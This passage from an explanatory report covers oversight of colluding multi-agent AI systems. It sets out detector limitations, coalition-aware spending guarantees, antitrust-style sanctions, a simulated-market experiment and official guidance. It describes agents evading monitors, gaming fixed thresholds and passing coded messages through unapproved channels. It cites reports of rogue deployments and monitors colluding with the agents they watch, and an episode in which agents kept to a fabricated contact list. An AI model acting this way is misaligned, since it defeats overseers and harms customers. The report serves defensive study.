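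J-PACT also requires every agent to run on the same model and honest agents to have similar roles. On Transfer, where agents had different jobs and the method observed each agent only once, its AUROC was close to chance. Even without colluding, a developer and a tester on the same project share ideas that an accountant doesn't. Because J-PACT compares agents only with one another, it would also miss a coalition that included every agent.

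Large systems also produce more false alarms because they contain more pairs of agents. The 1,200 agents on the message board in the Hugging Face incident could form 719,400 pairs. If each honest pair had a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, there would be about 7,200 false alarms even if no agents colluded. An overseer would therefore need a much stricter threshold. J-PACT's tests used only groups of four.

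### Who can see inside the agents

The methods differ in what a monitor has to see:

| Method | What the monitor needs | Examples of collusion |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | Messages | Optional, but they can help a lot |
| Regret | Actions and an exact scoring rule | Not needed |
| Probe | Every agent's activations | Needed |
| J-PACT | Every agent's activations, all from one model | Not needed |

A company that runs open-weight models on its own computers can read all their activations, but one that uses a closed model over the internet usually can't. If the ten purchasing agents used a closed model, its developer could read the activations and run the probes, but the developer might not know which agents belonged together or what cooperation the firm had approved.

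When agents belong to different organisations, there may be nobody who can see inside all of them. Ghanem therefore proposes a detector that uses only evidence visible from outside, such as messages, the timing of actions and the tools agents use. It would look for patterns across many runs, including links between what agents say and who benefits. Ghanem has not yet reported how well it works.

Outcomes alone can provide evidence of collusion over a long period. Suppose three suppliers' agents compete for 12 contracts and win in perfect rotation. If each were equally likely to win every contract, the chance of a perfect rotation would be about one in 89,000. The rotation is strong evidence that the winners weren't random, but it doesn't prove collusion, since a supplier that has just won a contract may be too busy to bid for the next one.

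Ghanem also suggests that organisations could give an auditor limited access to their agents' activations. For some of the group tests, each organisation could run its own probe and share only one score per agent. Scores from different models would first need a common scale, and an organisation that profited from the collusion would have a reason to report false scores.

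## Measures that restore a guarantee, and their costs

An oversight guarantee for a group of agents is complete only if it specifies:

- the largest coalition it tolerates;
- which instances count as one party;
- which shared causes of failure it covers;
- which kinds of communication it assumes the agents lack;
- the most harm the whole group can do.

Some methods already meet part of this standard. A single-prover proof holds no matter how many provers collude, and a payment rule that counts sources instead of votes includes an explicit statement of which failures it can survive.

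### The spending limit restated

The firm with ten purchasing agents began with a claim about one agent: a misbehaving agent can cost it at most $1,000 a day. Suppose the firm can absorb a loss of $5,000. The complete claim depends on which limit the payment software enforces:

| | Limit of $1,000 per agent | Shared limit of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest coalition tolerated | Five agents | All ten agents |
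| What counts as one party | All instances of a model, so no model can run more than five agents | Makes no difference |
| Shared causes of failure | No price list or other source may mislead more than five agents | Any cause that leaves the payment software working |
| Communication assumed absent | Messages that could recruit a sixth colluder | None |
| Largest loss in a day | $5,000 if the assumptions hold, $10,000 if not | $5,000 |

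If all ten agents run on one model, the individual limits fail if that model misbehaves. Running five agents on each of two models restores the guarantee when only one model misbehaves. The guarantee still fails if a false price list misleads the agents on the other model on the same day.

Both versions assume that the software works and that agents cannot open new accounts. They also cover only one day, so if the firm takes a week to notice a fraud, the shared limit allows a loss of $35,000.

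A shared limit works here because software can count dollars. The damage from a leaked secret or a hidden flaw in a codebase is harder for software to measure, so an operator may have to make large coalitions less likely instead of limiting what they can do.

### Lessons from human cartels

Governments have long experience of breaking up groups that collude. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts their methods into five kinds and proposes a version of each for AI agents. The paper draws on other researchers' experiments and includes no new ones.

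Sanctions make agents lose more from colluding than they gain. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for running a cartel. An operator could likewise deduct points from colluding agents, take away their tools or exclude them from a market. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Chica, Guo and Lerman in which simple pricing programs colluded less as the penalty for charging above-average prices increased, and hardly at all when it was large. Sanctions work only if the agents respond to losses and the operator knows which ones to punish.

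Leniency programs reward the first cartel member to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way. Banerjee has proposed a rule for pricing agents that protects the first seller to cut its price. If the other sellers retaliate, the market's operator makes up the first seller's lost income.

In the earlier pricing example, each seller could expect $500 from keeping its price high and $350 from undercutting, because the other would then charge the low price for good. Suppose the operator guarantees the first seller to undercut $50 a day from then on. Undercutting is now worth:

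80 + (0.9 × 50) / (1 − 0.9) = $530

Both sellers therefore want to be first. If both cut their prices on the same day, neither was first and the operator pays nothing.

The offer is less tempting to sellers that care about each other. Undercutting earns one seller an extra $30 but costs the other $220, so a seller that values each dollar of the other's income at more than about 14 cents of its own will keep the cartel going. Leniency therefore works only if the agents have separate interests, which instances of one model may not have. The agents must also recognise that they are colluding and supply evidence that somebody can check.

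Auditing needs complete records of agents' messages, actions and shared memory. With AI agents, unlike with people, auditors can rerun an episode without the messages and see whether the agents still act together. Idowu and colleagues recommend choosing some audits at random, so that agents can't behave well only when they expect one. If a firm audits a random 5% of days and an audit always exposes collusion, the firm has a 79% chance of catching agents within 30 days if they collude every day.

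Market design changes the conditions that make collusion possible. The European Commission got container shipping companies to stop announcing price rises they had not committed to. An operator could similarly hide agents' moves from one another, delay feedback, change their partners or mix models. These measures work only if the agents can still do their work with less information and cannot find another way to coordinate, such as through the timing of their actions.

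Some buyers make bidders sign a statement that they set their bids independently, which makes it easier to prosecute those who lie. Nobody can prosecute an AI agent, but other governance measures carry over. A company can keep the team that trains its agents away from the settings of its collusion detector, introduce agents in stages and let staff freeze the system. These measures require accurate records of each agent's model, training and instructions, and agents that accept shutdown.

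### Four obstacles

An operator can punish or reward the right agent only if it can tell which agent caused the harm. Better records often help, but sometimes no single step was decisive. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call this diffuse causation. For example, if ten agents each spend $600 with a worthless supplier, the firm loses $6,000 through payments that each looked small. Reid and colleagues argue that in such cases responsibility can rest only with the agents as a group.

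Agents are also easy to copy and alter. A developer could make a small change to a sanctioned model and redeploy it under a new name. Nobody has settled how much change makes it a different agent. A penalty tied to an agent's identity can therefore be no more severe than the trouble and expense of getting a new identity. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. They recommend tying every agent to an accountable person or organisation, but no widely trusted body issues such identities for agents on the open internet.

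To tell collusion from cooperation, an operator needs to know what honest agents would do. Economists can estimate a competitive price in a familiar market, but a new kind of work may have no such baseline. Agents with similar training may also act alike without coordinating. Idowu and colleagues warn that overly aggressive sanctions may lead agents to give up useful cooperation as well.

Finally, agents may learn to evade the detector instead of learning not to collude. Reid and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep the scores from safety monitors out of agents' training and rewards. This advice conflicts with a sanction that Idowu and colleagues propose, which deducts reward whenever a detector finds collusion. Suspending agents without training them on the result would reduce the conflict, but agents with a memory could still learn what led to a suspension.

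### Enforced sanctions in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sanctions prevent collusion better than a written ban. Two AI agents run rival firms that sell the same two products. In each round, they choose how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total output rises. The agents can't exchange messages, but they see past prices, quantities and profits.

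The firms can collude by dividing the market, with each making almost entirely one product. In the 2024 study by Lin and colleagues on which the experiment is based, each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. A product's price was 100 minus half its total output. Competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other, but the agents often ended up making near 80 and 5.

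Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how unevenly each firm divided its output between the products and how far one firm dominated each product. They compared both figures with the competitive level and gave each run a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). A firm that makes 80 units of one product and 5 of the other divides its output about 3.2 times as unevenly as a competing firm would, and anything above 2.5 times counts as severe.

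They compared three conditions:

- The agents had no rule against collusion.
- Each agent's instructions contained a written ban on collusion and market division.
- A program watched quantities and market shares, and responded to signs of collusion with warnings, then fines, then suspension from the market.

The program followed a governance graph, a public list of each status a firm can have and the permitted steps between them, including ways back to good standing. Fines ranged from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The agents were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of the same model and three mixed pairs. Each condition had 90 runs:

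| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Sanctions reduced the average tier for all six pairs. The written ban had no consistent effect. It lowered the average for two Grok agents from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for two GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60.

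The experiment rests on a simple condition for deterrence. Let *p* be the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, *S* the expected loss from the sanction, and *G* the extra profit from colluding. Collusion does not pay when:

*p* × *S* ≥ *G*

If colluding earns an extra $100 and leads to a sanction 25% of the time, the sanction must cost at least $400 to deter collusion. If the chance falls to 5%, it must cost at least $2,000. Sanctions therefore depend on good detection, which was easy here because the program saw every quantity the firms produced. The threat of punishment was not enough by itself, as the program acted in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines.

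### How far the market result goes

The program punished the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion. Agents moved away from those patterns, but they might have found another way to collude that neither the program nor the tiers would detect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who tested their own framework, acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds.

The tiers also don't measure harm to customers. With the costs and prices from the 2024 study, a split of 80 and 5 produces a total of 85 units of each product, compared with about 73 under competition. The price would be 57.5 instead of 63.3, so a run could count as severe collusion even though customers paid less. Some specialisation is also efficient, since each firm makes one product more cheaply.

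Pairing different models did not reduce collusion. Without a rule, mixed pairs had an average tier of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for pairs of the same model. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which diversity did reduce collusion among language models, so the effect may depend on the market and the models.

The experiment covered only two firms, relatively small models and no direct communication. Its sanctions worked by reducing profits, which the agents had been told to maximize. Such sanctions would be less effective against agents that shared another goal and would accept a fine to achieve it.

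Publishing the rules shows agents how to comply, but it may also show them how much they can get away with. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping secret the exact trigger for automatic limits on shared resources. An operator could publish the penalties but hide the thresholds.

### What official guidance asks for

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote their report for Australia's industry department, which published it in August 2026 without committing the government to any action. They group their advice by who has the power to act on it.

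A company that runs all the agents can give each instance its own identity, limit how many run at once, and make sure that shutting down one agent also shuts down any agents it started. It should also test the whole system, not only the individual agents.

When agents belong to several companies, the companies need a shared agreement. Reid and colleagues point out that collusion usually benefits the companies whose agents collude, while customers bear the cost. They cite evidence that margins at German petrol stations rose by about 36% in markets with two or three sellers after those sellers adopted pricing algorithms. Companies therefore have little reason to adopt controls voluntarily, so the agreement should make controls mandatory. It should also let the operator of the shared market monitor all the agents together and suspend any whose prices move suspiciously.

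On the open internet, nobody can impose such an agreement. Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat every unknown agent as untrustworthy and limit what their own agents can spend or do. These limits restore a guarantee about the company's own losses, but they don't stop other agents from colluding.

### What developers' risk reports assume

In a February 2026 report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists "limited opportunity for collusion" as support for its claim that the model cannot undermine the assessment of its alignment. Anthropic makes the same point in a broader risk report from that month, and it also counts constraints on the spread of complex plans among its safeguards.

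A coalition-aware guarantee should include these points in its assumptions about communication, and they are only as reliable as the barriers between instances. In July, agents in tests by OpenAI and AISI helped each other through channels that nobody had approved. A developer should therefore specify which channels it has closed and how it checked them. The tests ran without some of the usual safeguards, so they do not show that Anthropic's assumption was wrong for its own systems.

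METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR also warned that AI monitors might collude with the agents they watch. But METR believed that the agents of early 2026 lacked the judgement and reliability to sustain such a deployment through a serious investigation.

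A guarantee that relies on the agents' limited ability stops holding as models improve. A spending limit enforced by trusted software holds however capable the agents are, provided they can't break into the software.

### What the measures cost

Companies use teams of agents so the agents can divide work and share what they learn. Isolation removes much of that benefit. If ten agents each pick one of ten jobs at random, they cover only 6.5 jobs on average, because some pick the same one. If they could talk, they could cover all ten. A trusted program could assign the jobs instead, but only if somebody knows in advance what needs doing.

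Some restrictions also improve the agents' work. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text. In their example, a booking agent guesses the departure airport when a written request is vague, but asks for it when a field on a form is empty. They cite a study in which poor coordination between agents accounted for about a third of failures in multi-agent systems. Forms also leave less room for hidden messages, but they work only when the designer can anticipate what agents will need to tell each other.

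Using different models may also make teamwork harder. In the Hugging Face incident, instances of one model seemed to understand one another's very short messages, and agents based on different models might need longer explanations. Diversity also doesn't reliably stop errors from spreading. In AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude agent then created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

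Limits on harm delay honest work. Suppose each of the ten purchasing agents needs to spend $1,000 on 40% of days, independently of the others. They need $4,000 a day on average, but sometimes much more:

| Shared daily limit | Days when an honest purchase has to wait | Largest possible loss in a day |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 17% | $5,000 |
| $6,000 | 5% | $6,000 |
| $8,000 | 0.2% | $8,000 |
| $10,000 | None | $10,000 |

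Delays would be more common if the agents tended to need money at the same time, for example at the end of a month.

The firm could let a person approve spending above the limit, but each person can review only a limited number of requests. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, and slowing or pausing agents when requests exceed it. If the agents propose 2,000 payments a day and one person can check 200 carefully, the firm has to hire ten reviewers or check only one payment in ten.

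### Whether the costs are worth paying

One reason to accept these drawbacks is that monitors miss many attempts to collude, while a limit on total harm works even if the firm never discovers the collusion. The risk can also change suddenly, because a firm that updates its model may change all ten agents on the same day. A good safety record with the old model would be weak evidence that the new one is safe.

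The argument against these measures is that a firm must accept delays and isolation every day to prevent something that may rarely happen. Neither the COLOSSEUM experiments nor the Hugging Face attack shows how often agents would collude in ordinary use. Strict oversight could also make collusion harder to see. Reid and colleagues warn that agents whose goals conflict with a monitor's rules may adapt by sending coded messages.

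How much the firm stands to lose can matter more than how likely collusion is. Suppose the $5,000 limit causes delays that cost the firm an average of $20 a day. The limit reduces the loss from a fraud by all ten agents from $10,000 to $5,000, so it is worthwhile only if such frauds happen on more than one day in 250. If a similar limit prevented a loss of $50 million at the same daily cost, it would be worthwhile if the loss would otherwise happen more than once in 2.5 million days. Nobody knows the rate of collusion well enough to say whether the first limit is worthwhile, but deciding on the second doesn't require a precise estimate.

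Strict limits are better suited to actions that are very costly or impossible to reverse, such as transferring large sums or deleting the only copy of a database. Where a firm can easily correct mistakes, it can let agents cooperate more and rely on audits and sanctions.

Competition may push firms towards weaker limits than this reasoning supports. Anthropic expects some institutions to become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper than people. A firm that waits for human approval could lose business to one that doesn't, especially if customers or the public would bear most of the harm from collusion. Shared rules would remove that disadvantage among the firms they covered.
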